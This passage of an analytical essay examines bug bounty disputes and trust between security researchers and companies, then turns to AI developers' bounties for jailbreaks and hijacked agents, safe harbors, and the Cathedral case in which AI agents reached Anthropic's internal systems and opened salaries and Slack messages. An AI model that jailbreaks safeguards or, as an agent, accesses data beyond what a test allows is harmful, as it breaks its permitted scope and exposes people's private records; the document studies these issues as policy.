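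Google had the same problem as curl, although it could afford far more reviewers. In March 2026 it warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, many of them about trivial or imaginary flaws (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). On October 1 it stopped accepting most reports to its open-source bounty program, which paid between $100 and $31,337. Google blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It plans to redesign the program and expects to give an update in early 2027.

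A company has less reason to pay when a program is about to stop, but Google said that the pause would not affect reports it had already received. Google still runs other bounty programs. Wang and colleagues found that few hunters move between its programs, but they would still learn from the news if Google refused to pay for many of the reports. Google had promised nothing to hunters who had spent September looking for a flaw but hadn't yet reported it.

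### What cheap bug-finding does to the value of a relationship

AI also finds real flaws, so invalid reports are only part of the change. Keverenge writes that Google's own AI agents have found flaws that people had missed for years. Tools like these leave a company better off if it loses its outside testers.

The earlier bounty program example can show how much this might matter. The program received 40 valid reports per period and gained $20,000 from each, and δ for the whole program was 0.9. Suppose that each invalid report also costs the company $200 to check, and that better tools may raise its fallback from $15,000 to $25,000 per report.

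| Situation | Gain per period | What the company loses if the program ends |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $800,000 | $7.2 million |
| 10 invalid reports for each valid one | $720,000 | $6.5 million |
| 80 invalid reports for each valid one | $160,000 | $1.4 million |
| Better in-house tools | $400,000 | $3.6 million |
| Better tools and 10 invalid reports for each valid one | $320,000 | $2.9 million |
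| Better tools and 80 invalid reports for each valid one | −$240,000 | Nothing, as it gains by closing |

The last column shows the most the company can lose by refusing to pay, which is its loss if every hunter leaves. With 80 invalid reports for each valid one, this loss is still more than the $1 million the company could save by refusing all 40 bounties in a period. But hunters will also suspect that a program with so many invalid reports may not last. If the risk of closure lowers δ from 0.9 to 0.8, the company would lose only $640,000, and a selfish company would refuse to pay anybody.

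A flood of invalid reports also makes justified complaints harder to believe. Suppose a program receives 100 reports, correctly rejects 80 and wrongly rejects two of the other 20. If everyone it rejects is equally likely to complain, about one complaint in 40 is justified. If it receives 1,000 reports, with the same 20 valid and the same two wrongly rejected, only about one complaint in 490 is justified. Other hunters would then have good reason to ignore most complaints, and a company could occasionally cheat without much risk to its reputation.

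Hunters may also become easier to replace. Maillart and colleagues attribute the success of bounties to the variety of people who take part, whose different skills and habits reveal flaws that others miss. If a thousand hunters run the same AI model on the same code, many of them will find the same flaws. The company then loses little when one of them leaves, and each hunter is more likely to be told, truthfully, that someone else reported the flaw first.

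This doesn't apply to hunters who find what the models can't. A company with more reports than it can handle has good reason to answer quickly when a hunter's last ten reports were valid, and to pay her well enough that she sends the next one. AI may also make reports much cheaper to check, which would restore some of the value of dealing with strangers. Wang and colleagues list how well AI can sort reports as an open question. Until companies can check reports cheaply and reliably, they are likely to rely more on people they already know, and a talented newcomer may have trouble getting anyone to read her first report.

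## Broken bounty promises and what followed

A few disputes between hunters and companies became public in enough detail to test whether reputation protects hunters. If it does, a hunter whom a company mistreats should stop cooperating, others should follow, and the company should try to win them back. In the best-known cases, the aggrieved hunters did stop cooperating, and most companies changed something. There is much less evidence that other hunters left.

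### Facebook and the post on Mark Zuckerberg's page

In 2013 Facebook offered $500 or more to anyone who found a flaw in its systems, according to TechNewsWorld's *No Bounty for Zuckerberg Page Hacker, Facebook Says*. Khalil Shreateh, an unemployed Palestinian programmer, found a way to post on the pages of users who weren't his friends. He reported it twice, pointing Facebook to a music video he had posted on a stranger's page. The security team dismissed him, so in August he wrote about the flaw on Mark Zuckerberg's own page. Facebook confirmed the flaw, disabled his account and refused to pay, because he had broken its terms by testing on real users.

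Facebook admitted to handling Shreateh badly. In *Facebook admits mistakes, but still won't pay out to researcher*, Cluley quotes Joe Sullivan, then the company's chief security officer, as saying that the reports lacked the detail needed to reproduce the flaw and that his staff should have told Shreateh so. Sullivan promised clearer emails and better instructions for bug hunters, but still refused to pay because he said Shreateh could have used a test account.

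Even people who sympathized with Shreateh disagreed about whether Facebook had broken a promise. Cluley criticized the company's curt replies but supported its refusal to pay. Others collected money for Shreateh, and AFP's *Web users reward Palestinian who exposed Facebook flaw* (2013) reported that 178 people gave $11,035 in one day. Marc Maiffret, the security expert who organized the campaign, hoped it would remind researchers of the greater goal of helping the internet community, even when companies frustrated them. The donations compensated Shreateh at no cost to Facebook. If hunters could count on such collections, they would have less reason to avoid companies that don't pay.

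Facebook's program kept growing. It received 14,763 reports in 2013, more than three times as many as in 2012, according to The Next Web's *Facebook paid 330 security researchers $1.5M in 2013* (2014). VentureBeat reported that the number rose to 17,011 in 2014. Most reports were worthless, but dividing the total payments for 2014 by the average payment implies that Facebook paid for about 730 flaws that year, compared with 687 valid ones in 2013.

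These figures rule out a mass boycott but not a small one. In the earlier bounty example, losing 0.35% of a program's value was enough to make a false refusal unprofitable. For Facebook in 2014, 0.35% of all reports would have been about 60, too few for anyone to notice in a total that was changing by thousands each year.

### DJI's late terms

The Chinese drone maker DJI announced a bounty program in August 2017, with rewards of $100 to $30,000, as Meyer (2017) reported in *Drone-Maker DJI Wants You to Find Its Weak Spots*. The researcher Kevin Finisterre found he could read customers' flight logs and see photos of their passports and driver's licenses. Some logs belonged to accounts with government and military addresses, according to Techdirt's *Drone-Maker DJI Offers Bug Bounty Program, Then Threatens Bug-Finder With The CFAA* (2017). DJI told him the flaw was in scope.

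DJI then sent him an agreement that would have stopped him from taking public credit and gave him no protection from legal action, according to TechSpot's *Security researcher gives up $30,000 bug bounty*. While he was negotiating, DJI's lawyers in China sent a notice that he might face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, SecurityWeek reported. Gizmodo reported that the agreement required him to destroy everything he had found or risk prosecution. His own lawyers called the agreement "extremely risky". In November he gave up the $30,000 and published his findings, along with some of the correspondence.

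DJI accused him of accessing its servers without authorization and publishing confidential messages. It also said he had refused its standard terms and that it had already paid other researchers who accepted them.

DJI and Finisterre disagreed about the negotiations, but DJI had advertised the reward before he could see the conditions. He learned only after reporting his finding that the terms required his silence and left him open to prosecution. DJI also had little reputation to lose, because the program was three months old and few bounty hunters relied on it. But the company misjudged Finisterre, who valued credit and legal safety more than $30,000.

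### Uber's payment to intruders

Five days after Finisterre published, Uber admitted that it had used its bounty program to hide a theft. In late 2016, two intruders had copied the records of 57 million passengers and drivers and demanded money. Joe Sullivan, who had refused to pay Shreateh, was by then Uber's security chief. His team paid the intruders $100,000 through the bounty program, ten times its usual maximum. The intruders signed agreements that falsely said they had taken no data.

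Uber's new chief executive disclosed the payment in November 2017 and fired Sullivan. The company paid $148 million to settle with the states. In 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025 and held that a company can't authorize access retroactively.

Uber kept its promise to the intruders, so its failure differs from the others. But the case shows that promises of secrecy can fail when the people who made them lose control of the company. The large penalties came from state governments and prosecutors, while bounty hunters did Uber little visible harm. In 2018 Uber revised its program's rules to separate research from extortion.

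### Complaints about Apple

In September 2021 the *Washington Post* reported that many researchers found Apple slow to fix flaws and thought it often paid less than it owed. Apple's head of security engineering called the bounty program a runaway success, but said the company was working to correct its mistakes.

Two weeks later, a researcher named Denis Tokarev published three unpatched iPhone flaws. He had reported them to Apple that spring along with a fourth, which Apple fixed in July without crediting him. Apple apologized and promised to name him in its next update, but left him out again. He warned Apple that he would publish the remaining flaws and waited ten days before doing so. Apple then apologized for the delay and told him it was still investigating.

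Apple's larger changes came more slowly. In October 2022 it opened a website where researchers can follow their reports, and said it now evaluated nearly all reports within two weeks. In October 2025 it doubled its top reward to $2 million and introduced "target flags", markers inside its operating systems that a researcher captures to prove how far an attack got. The flag determines the reward, and Apple pays once it has verified the flag, even if it hasn't fixed the flaw, so a researcher who captures one depends much less on Apple's judgment.

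Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, presents Apple's expanded program as a better model for companies. It is unclear how much the 2021 complaints influenced the expansion. Spyware makers pay millions for attacks on iPhones, so Apple had a strong reason to raise its rewards even without the complaints.

### Microsoft and the Windows leaks of 2026

On April 2, 2026, someone using the name Nightmare Eclipse published working attack code for an unpatched flaw in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. Nightmare Eclipse published five more Windows flaws by late May. Attackers exploited three of the six before Microsoft patched them, according to CyberScoop's *Nightmare Eclipse incident shows the researcher-vendor fights may never fully go away*.

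The researcher accused Microsoft of withholding bounties, removing credit from at least one advisory and deleting the account used to report flaws. Microsoft said it had received no details of the six flaws before publication. On May 27 it called such releases "never justifiable" and said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against those responsible. It also complained that its teams had been working around the clock, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Dispute with Security Researcher Escalates as Sides Trade Threats* (2026).

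Within a day, dozens of other researchers described their own bad experiences with Microsoft's security team, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on the rules for security research. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bounty program, predicted that the threat would make researchers trust the company less. On June 1, five days after its first statement, Microsoft said it had "no intention to pursue action" against people for publishing research. It conceded that some of its dealings with researchers had "fallen short", according to The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*, but did not address the specific allegations.

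The next day, researcher Ammar Askar published a way to steal access tokens for GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, through the company's VS Code editor. He gave GitHub an hour's notice. Askar said that Microsoft had silently fixed an earlier flaw he reported, had not credited him, and had denied that the flaw affected security. He said he would therefore publish any future VS Code flaws, according to The Record's *Researcher publishes GitHub token-stealing exploit, blames Microsoft's disclosure process*. Microsoft fixed the new flaw on June 3, Ofonagoro reported in *New GitHub Zero-Day Exposed Developer Tokens to Attackers*.

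Nightmare Eclipse kept publishing Windows flaws after Microsoft softened its position. Microsoft's June updates dealt with four of the published flaws, including one it had first tried to fix in 2020, as Sophos (2026) noted. Hours later the researcher released a seventh flaw, according to *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day* (Constantin, 2026).

In September the researcher gave his name as Abdelhamid Naceri and told a different story about his motives. "It was never about the bounties," he wrote. He had worked for Microsoft's security response team in Germany until it dismissed him in September 2024. *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) describes a message, published by Naceri, in which a Microsoft vice president said Naceri might have shared information about a vulnerability with outsiders. Naceri says Microsoft never told him which vulnerability or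 which outsiders. He says he turned down €55,000 plus a year's salary, then spent more than $200,000 on a lawsuit in which a German court upheld the dismissal.

The largest supposed bounty dispute of 2026 was, for the man at its center, mainly about losing his job. Researchers who sided with him in May had heard about missing payments and credit but could not verify either. Their support shows how easily people can rally around a case they have misunderstood, though it doesn't make their own complaints about Microsoft false. Askar's grievance is much closer to an ordinary broken promise.

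### Publication as punishment

A hunter who only threatens to stop sending reports can't do much to a company that expects little more from her. She can do far more by publishing the flaw she has already found. With that possibility, the condition for a selfish company to pay her becomes:

b ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (v − b − o) + p × L

The new term is p, the chance that the tester publishes, times L, what publication would cost the company. The student with a δ of 0.2 could threaten a developer with a loss of only $5,000 in future business, too little to protect her $25,000 bounty. If publication would cost the developer $200,000 in emergency repairs and lost customers, a 10% chance that she publishes adds an expected loss of $20,000, which makes up the difference. This may be one reason companies pay strangers they never expect to hear from again.

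The threat is fairly credible because she gives up much less by publishing than by leaving a good program. The company has already refused her the bounty, and publishing at least earns her public credit for the discovery. She can also do it alone. If the company has deleted her account, as Naceri alleged, she has even less to lose because the relationship is already over.

Publishing a flaw is usually lawful as well. *Policy Pulse* reported no known case in which American prosecutors had charged a researcher under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely for publishing attack code. It also noted that Microsoft once hired a researcher, known as SandboxEscaper, who had published unpatched Windows flaws. Moussouris told CyberScoop that researchers may report, withhold, sell or publish a flaw, but may not use it to extort or attack people. A hunter therefore can't safely threaten to publish unless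 she is paid, so the company has to guess what she might do.

A hunter's threat to publish also weakens once the company repairs the flaw. A company that stalls a hunter, quietly fixes the flaw and then rejects her report risks little more than embarrassment. Publication hurts the company most while the flaw is still open, which is also when publication most endangers users.

Those users had done nothing to the hunter. A Windows laptop owner can't repair Defender, and she bears most of the loss if attackers use a published flaw to steal her files. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise, told CyberScoop that irresponsible disclosure also hurts the people who respond to attacks. Naceri also targeted companies that had not dismissed him. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits* (Arghire, 2026) reports that he published attacks on products from all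 three companies in September.

Publication also fails as a deterrent if it continues whatever the company does, because a company that expects the same punishment either way has no selfish reason to apologize. TechSpot's *New Windows zero-day turns Microsoft's own security fix into a path* (2026) reported that Naceri released another Windows flaw on the day of Microsoft's November updates, more than five months after the company withdrew its threat.

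### Fixed deadlines

A deadline announced in advance avoids some of these problems. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has worked this way since 2014. It gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details. If the company meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets only seven days. Since July 2025 the team has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires.

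Anyone can check whether Project Zero's 90-day deadline has passed, so no one has to decide who behaved badly. The team doesn't ask for money, so its threat to publish an unfixed flaw can't be mistaken for extortion. The company can always avoid the punishment by fixing the flaw in time. The threat is credible even when carrying it out would be unpleasant, because if Project Zero made an exception for one company, every other company would ask for one.

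In January 2015, Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the repair, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft (2015) objected that researchers and software companies should work together to protect customers. Google kept its deadline for publishing flaws but added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies with a repair nearly ready. In 2018, companies took an average of about 80 days to fix a flaw that Project Zero reported, compared with 52 days in 2021. The deadline probably helped, though companies had other reasons to get faster.

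Microsoft had proposed a narrower trigger for early publication in 2010. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, researchers wait for the repair unless attacks are already under way, in which case they may publish earlier in coordination with the company. Outsiders can observe attacks too, so researchers don't have to rely on the company's word. But this trigger puts no pressure on a company that leaves a flaw open for years if nobody notices an attack.

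Neither rule does much for a hunter cheated by a company. A deadline penalizes slow repair, but most of the complaints against Facebook, Apple and Microsoft were also about payment or credit. Project Zero's staff can ignore bounties because Google pays them salaries, but an independent hunter who sets her own deadline and publishes without permission may lose her reward and, in some programs, her legal protection. A deadline also makes sense only if the company can fix the flaw in time, and some jailbreaks of AI models have no complete fix.

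### How much the companies lost

| Case | Alleged breach | Publicity | Observed loss to the company | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2013 | Refused a bounty of at least $500 | International | No fall in yearly reports | Clearer instructions, but no payment |
| Uber, 2016 | Disguised a $100,000 ransom as a bounty | Worldwide, a year later | $148 million settlement | New rules on extortion |
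| DJI, 2017 | Legal threat and late terms for a $30,000 bounty | Technology press | One researcher, and an embarrassing disclosure | No known payment to Finisterre |
| Apple, 2021 | Slow repairs, low payments, missing credit | International | Three flaws published before repair | Faster answers, later higher and more checkable rewards |
| Microsoft and Naceri, 2026 | Disputed, from missing bounties to an unfair dismissal | International | At least 11 Windows flaws published, some used in attacks | Withdrew its threat |
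| Microsoft and Askar, 2026 | Fixed a flaw without credit | Technology press | One researcher's private VS Code reports | Fixed the new flaw within a day or so |

Larger breaches did not consistently lead to larger observed losses for companies. Askar complained about a missing credit and stopped sending Microsoft private reports on a major product. Facebook refused to pay a man whose name appeared in newspapers around the world, but bug hunters sent it more reports the next year.

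Microsoft's quick retreat is the best evidence that companies care about their reputation with bounty hunters. No court had ordered it, and the company can't have measured a fall in reports within five days. Its managers must have expected researchers' anger to hurt the company, although they may have worried just as much about customers and the press.

The companies mostly fixed what future bounty hunters would see. Facebook rewrote its instructions but still didn't pay Shreateh. Microsoft promised to treat all researchers respectfully without saying whether it owed anyone a bounty. This is roughly what a selfish company would do, because it stands to gain only from future reports, and paying for an old grievance may attract more claims. So a hunter can't expect public anger to get her paid, even if it improves the program for others.

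There is little evidence that bounty hunters punish companies on behalf of people they don't know. Finisterre, Tokarev and Askar acted on their own grievances, and many of the researchers who criticized Microsoft in May were describing how the company had treated them. Nightmare Eclipse claimed that other researchers had offered help and handed over flaws they had found. That would be collective punishment, but nobody has confirmed the claim.

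In 2020, HackerOne removed Voatz, the maker of a mobile voting app, from its bug bounty platform. According to Simpson, Voatz had denied researchers' findings and withdrawn legal protection for independent testing, and some of those involved said it had reported a researcher to the FBI. HackerOne needed to keep bounty hunters' trust and could act for all of them at once. Acting against a company the size of Microsoft would be harder, because Microsoft takes reports through its own website and could keep doing so.

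All these companies survived, but that is weak evidence, because an unpaid bounty was unlikely to bankrupt a company like Facebook. A more serious problem is that the record omits companies that settled quietly and those whose hunters signed agreements not to talk. The known disputes could therefore make companies look either worse or better than they are. disclose.io maintains a public archive of legal threats against researchers, which helps hunters look up a company's past, but it also depends on someone coming forward.

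Microsoft could answer part of the question. It knows how many valid private reports established researchers sent it in the months before and after May 27, 2026, and how many of those researchers never sent another.

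## AI developers' bounties and the protection they offer researchers

AI developers pay security bounties for ordinary software flaws, such as one that exposes customers' data, and safeguard bounties for ways to make a model do something its developer tried to prevent. Safeguard bounties leave much more to the developer's judgment, because honest people often disagree about whether a safeguard flaw exists and how serious it is.

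### What the programs pay for

OpenAI runs three programs. The table compares them with the bounty that Google launched for its AI products in October 2025.

| Program | What it rewards | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | $172,000 with bonuses | The public |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account bans | $7,500 | The public |
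| OpenAI biology bounty | A prompt that defeats a model's biological safeguards | $25,000 in the spring 2026 round, doubled that July | People OpenAI has vetted, under an NDA |
| Google AI bounty | Attacks that make an AI product leak data or act against its user | $30,000 with bonuses, at launch | The public |

Each company's own staff decide whether a report qualifies. OpenAI's top security reward is about 23 times its top safety reward. One likely reason is that OpenAI would suffer much of the harm from an intrusion into its servers, while a hijacked agent mainly harms the person using it. Serious security flaws are also hard to find, and criminals pay well for them.

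An earlier OpenAI listing, *Bug Bounty Program*, offered security rewards of $200 to $20,000. OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a main product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, according to *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026). Bonuses for quality, loyalty and temporary campaigns make up the rest of the $172,000.

OpenAI also promised to pay the difference to anyone who had reported a flaw in the 30 days before the increase. Schock says the rewards quadrupled, so a hunter who earned $7,500 for a critical flaw in October might receive another $22,500. OpenAI didn't owe her that money. But without it, she would have learned that she should have waited a few weeks to report the flaw, and hunters would hold back reports whenever they heard a rumor of higher rewards.

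The loyalty scheme has five levels. A hunter who wants to reach the next level is more likely to come back, which raises δ and gives a selfish developer more reason to treat her fairly. But she also loses more by leaving, so she may accept an unfair rejection that would otherwise have driven her away.

Ordinary jailbreaks earn nothing in the public programs. OpenAI excludes them from its safety bounty, including those that only produce rude language or facts easily found with a search engine. Google also excluded them in 2025, arguing that harmful content requires long-term work on many examples and that paying per report is the wrong approach. Developers mostly buy jailbreaks in limited campaigns from people they select. Anthropic made an exception in February 2025, when it invited the public to attack a new safeguard for about a week. It paid a total of $55,000 to the four people who got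 through all eight levels.

Security bounties may be moving in the same direction. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its program into public and private parts after a flood of machine-written reports.

### Why safeguard flaws are harder to judge

Most software flaws have a clear test. If a bounty hunter logs in as one customer and can read another customer's files, the software has a flaw, and the company's staff can confirm it by repeating her steps.

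A model's alarming answer to a biology question matters only if it is correct, the reader couldn't easily have found it elsewhere, and somebody could use it to do harm. Few people who run bounties can judge all of that, and the experts who can may disagree. OpenAI's biology bounty avoids part of this problem by fixing the questions in advance. But a fixed test also has arbitrary limits. The spring 2026 round covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so a prompt that worked on the same model in ChatGPT would have been out of scope.

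Models also give different answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's safety bounty requires that an attack on an agent work at least half the time, so the result depends on how many times the staff try it. If they try it ten times, an attack that really works 60% of the time has a 17% chance of working fewer than five times, and they will reject a valid report. An attack that works only 40% of the time has a 37% chance of passing. With 100 attempts, the chances of these errors fall to about 2% and 3%.

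An honest developer that tests each report ten times will therefore turn away about one in six hunters whose attacks work 60% of the time. To outsiders, these rejections look the same as cheating. If the developer published how many attempts it made and how many succeeded, a hunter could at least see whether she had been unlucky.

A researcher may not know which safeguard she got past. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* points out that an outsider can't easily tell whether a separate filter blocked her request, the model declined it, or the app cut the answer short. Developers can also change any of these without notice, so an attack that worked on Monday may fail when the staff try it on Thursday.

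Duplicates are also harder to define. Two hunters who find the same programming error can usually point to the same lines of code, but nobody may know whether two differently worded prompts exploit the same weakness in a model until the developer tries to fix it. The biology bounty offered its full reward only for the first universal jailbreak, so a second tester had no claim to it, even with a quite different method.

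A developer that accepts a report may be able to fix only part of the problem. It can often block one prompt within hours, but similar prompts may still work, and removing the underlying weakness could require retraining the model. OpenAI's safety bounty may reward flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation requirement makes sense for a team that has to fix the flaws it pays for, but it also means that a tester who finds a deep weakness with no known fix is less likely to be paid than one who finds a shallow weakness.

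Jailbreaks are also riskier to publish than software flaws. Once users have installed a repair, the details of a software flaw are mostly harmless and help other programmers avoid the same mistake. A jailbreak may keep working on the original model after a partial repair, and it may also work on other companies' models, including open models that people have already downloaded and nobody can recall. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep the prompts and the dangerous answers secret. That reason doesn't apply to how long a developer took to respond or how much it paid, but the NDA for OpenAI's spring biology round covered all communications.

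Anthropic is stricter with other companies than with itself. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that from 2027 Anthropic will give them 30 days to deal with serious flaws it finds in their software. Anthropic shortened the deadline because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. That argument applies equally to flaws in Anthropic's own servers, but its bounty rules give researchers no date after which they may publish. Anthropic has a better case for delaying publication of jailbreaks.

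### Account bans and safe harbors

A researcher who tests a model outside these programs usually needs an ordinary account, which the developer can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and 22 colleagues, described how this affects research. At the time, the leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research on most sensitive flaws. The image-generation company Midjourney had banned Reid Southen, a film artist and co-author of the paper, after he showed that its model would reproduce images from well-known films.

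The paper bases its account of how bans affected other people on informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem was. It reports that many researchers waited to see what happened to the first person who tried a new kind of test, then did only what that person had done without being punished. Some chose safer subjects, and others showed their findings only to a few friends. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's access programs, while people without contacts might never hear back.

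News of bad treatment did spread among these researchers, as the theory of collective punishment requires, and many of them held back. But this may not have punished the companies. A company that scares away bounty hunters loses private reports it wanted. If it scares away researchers who publish embarrassing findings about its model, it may be better off, at least until a flaw they would have exposed causes harm. Concern for its reputation among testers therefore gives a developer much less reason to protect researchers who publish such findings than to pay those who report flaws privately.

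Criminals could try to abuse a safe harbor by claiming to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts deserve protection, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The first option would help critics more, because the company would no longer choose who may test its model.

Developers have since changed some of their terms. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to academic safety research in 2024, after seeing a draft of the proposal. In March 2026 it began paying the public to hijack its agents and look for ways around its account bans. According to SecurityWeek, the program follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with several additions. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a researcher must also recommend a way to fix or limit the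 problem to earn the full $7,500. OpenAI's announcement does not mention what happens if its automated systems suspend the researcher's account in the meantime.

HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorized, to take no legal action over it, and to exempt researchers from terms of service that would forbid it. The company also agrees to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized work. The safe harbor covers tests for unfair or unsafe behavior, which the Justice Department's policy on security research may leave out. It applies only to companies that adopt it and to systems they control. A common text still helps, because researchers can learn it once and a company that refuses to adopt it has to explain why.

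In 2025 Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow common rules for testing. Developers would set up disclosure programs that covered a wide range of flaws and included a legal safe harbor. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, since an attack on one company's model often works on another's.

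Shared reporting could also make promises easier to enforce, though that was not its main purpose. If an outside body recorded when each report arrived, a developer could no longer falsely claim that someone else had reported the same flaw earlier. A developer would also find it harder to hide a flaw that three competitors knew about. But a collection of working jailbreaks would be extremely valuable to criminals, and each additional recipient would make a leak more likely.

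### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 a company accused a tester of breaking promises, an accusation that testers usually make against companies. Cathedral, the security firm that now works with OpenAI, was only a few months old, and its four founders had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Investors already valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion, and at least three federal agencies had hired it, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026).

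Cathedral used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's bounty program. The agents got in through business software that Anthropic, like many companies, buys from outside vendors. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. Cathedral reported this to Anthropic earlier in October and also told the vendors, whom it did not name publicly. The *Washington Post* obtained a draft of Cathedral's report and broke the story on October 26. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) gives the fullest retelling.

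Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic user account records. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. It disabled the affected software until the vendor confirmed a fix. Anthropic also informed federal officials and found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

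Anthropic also complained that Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security, had not fully followed the bounty rules, and had not disclosed everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral maintained that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Its spokesperson declined to comment further.

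The charge of exaggeration is partly a matter of opinion. Cathedral's draft called the findings a wake-up call for every company in the United States, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). Cathedral also stressed that its agents had needed less than 12 hours. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Both statements can be true if Cathedral counted the hours from when it turned to the vendors' software, but they give very different impressions of Anthropic's defenses.

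Alex Stamos, now security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the *Post* and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He considered connected outside software a risk for everyone, but thought Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. Even if Cathedral was right about the weakness, it could have broken the rules while finding it.

The press accounts don't identify which rule Anthropic had in mind. Its published rules suggest a few possibilities:

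- **Scope.** Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy excludes systems that a contractor runs. If the software fell under that exclusion, Cathedral had no permission to attack it and perhaps no safe harbor. But if the weakness lay in how Anthropic had connected or configured the software, Cathedral could argue that it was testing Anthropic.
- **When to stop.** A hunter must stop as soon as she can prove that a flaw exists, and one salary record would seem to be enough. Cathedral might answer that the transcripts and Slack messages came from separate systems, each of which needed its own proof. AI agents make this rule harder to follow, because they can open a great many files before a person checks on them.
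- **Secrecy.** Anthropic requires written confirmation before a hunter tells others about a flaw. A senior official told the *Post* that Cathedral's report was circulating in the government. It isn't public whether Anthropic had agreed to that, or who gave the draft to the newspaper.

Anthropic's complaint about incomplete disclosure should be the easiest to settle. Anthropic has its own records of what happened, and Cathedral should have records of what its agents did. A neutral expert could probably compare the two and say whether Cathedral had left anything out. Without that comparison, other testers have only each side's word, and each side had reasons to slant its account.

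Cathedral sells security, so a frightening report about a famous company helps it advertise. People familiar with the project told the *Post* that Cathedral had wanted to highlight the security problems of leading American AI developers. Anthropic wanted to reassure its customers and was already in conflict with the administration. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a list of companies barred from federal systems because the company refused to let its technology be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

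There is less reason to think that Anthropic broke a promise. In the published accounts, Cathedral doesn't accuse it of withholding a reward or threatening a lawsuit. Anthropic cut off the agents' access, as any company would with an intruder, and had already detected some of the activity through its monitoring. Its public criticism could still worry other bounty hunters, who can't tell whether it was defending its rules or punishing someone who had embarrassed it. Anthropic could have helped them by naming the rule at issue.

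The theory of repeated dealings predicts that Anthropic would have little influence over a tester like Cathedral. A freelance hunter who breaks the rules risks losing future bounties, which may be a large part of her income. Cathedral had raised $160 million from investors, so future bounties from Anthropic can't have mattered much to it. It stood to gain far more from attention and government contracts than from bounties.

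Anthropic's accusation also didn't stop a competitor from working with Cathedral. On November 2, a week after the story broke, OpenAI announced a partnership with the firm, and Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, praised OpenAI for "setting an important example". The two companies had probably been talking for some time. OpenAI may have doubted the accusation, or it may have thought Cathedral would be easier to control if it worked under contract alongside OpenAI's staff. New York's diamond dealers would have waited for their arbitrators to decide who was at fault, but AI developers have no arbitrators. A tester who has just embarrassed one developer may also look more attractive to the others.

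## Evaluators inside AI companies: access and the right to publish

A bug bounty hunter can look for security flaws in a company's systems without asking for access, but a third-party evaluator has to ask the developer for records to learn how a model behaved during training. The evaluator often needs the developer's approval again to publish what it finds in them. Between 2023 and 2026, developers gave evaluators much more access and freedom to publish, but kept most of the decisions about both for themselves.

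### From informal pilots to reviewed reports

METR's best-known early work was a test of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, when the team was still part of the Alignment Research Center. The team also tested Anthropic's Claude. Some people later called this work auditing, and METR corrected them in 2024. The team had worked under NDAs, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and the companies had made no formal commitment to consider the results when deciding on release. OpenAI had supplied several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and hadn't let the team fine-tune them. Fine-tuning means training a model further, which can bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

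The public knew of these limits because OpenAI listed them in its system card. Otherwise, the NDAs could have kept OpenAI's treatment of the team from affecting its reputation.

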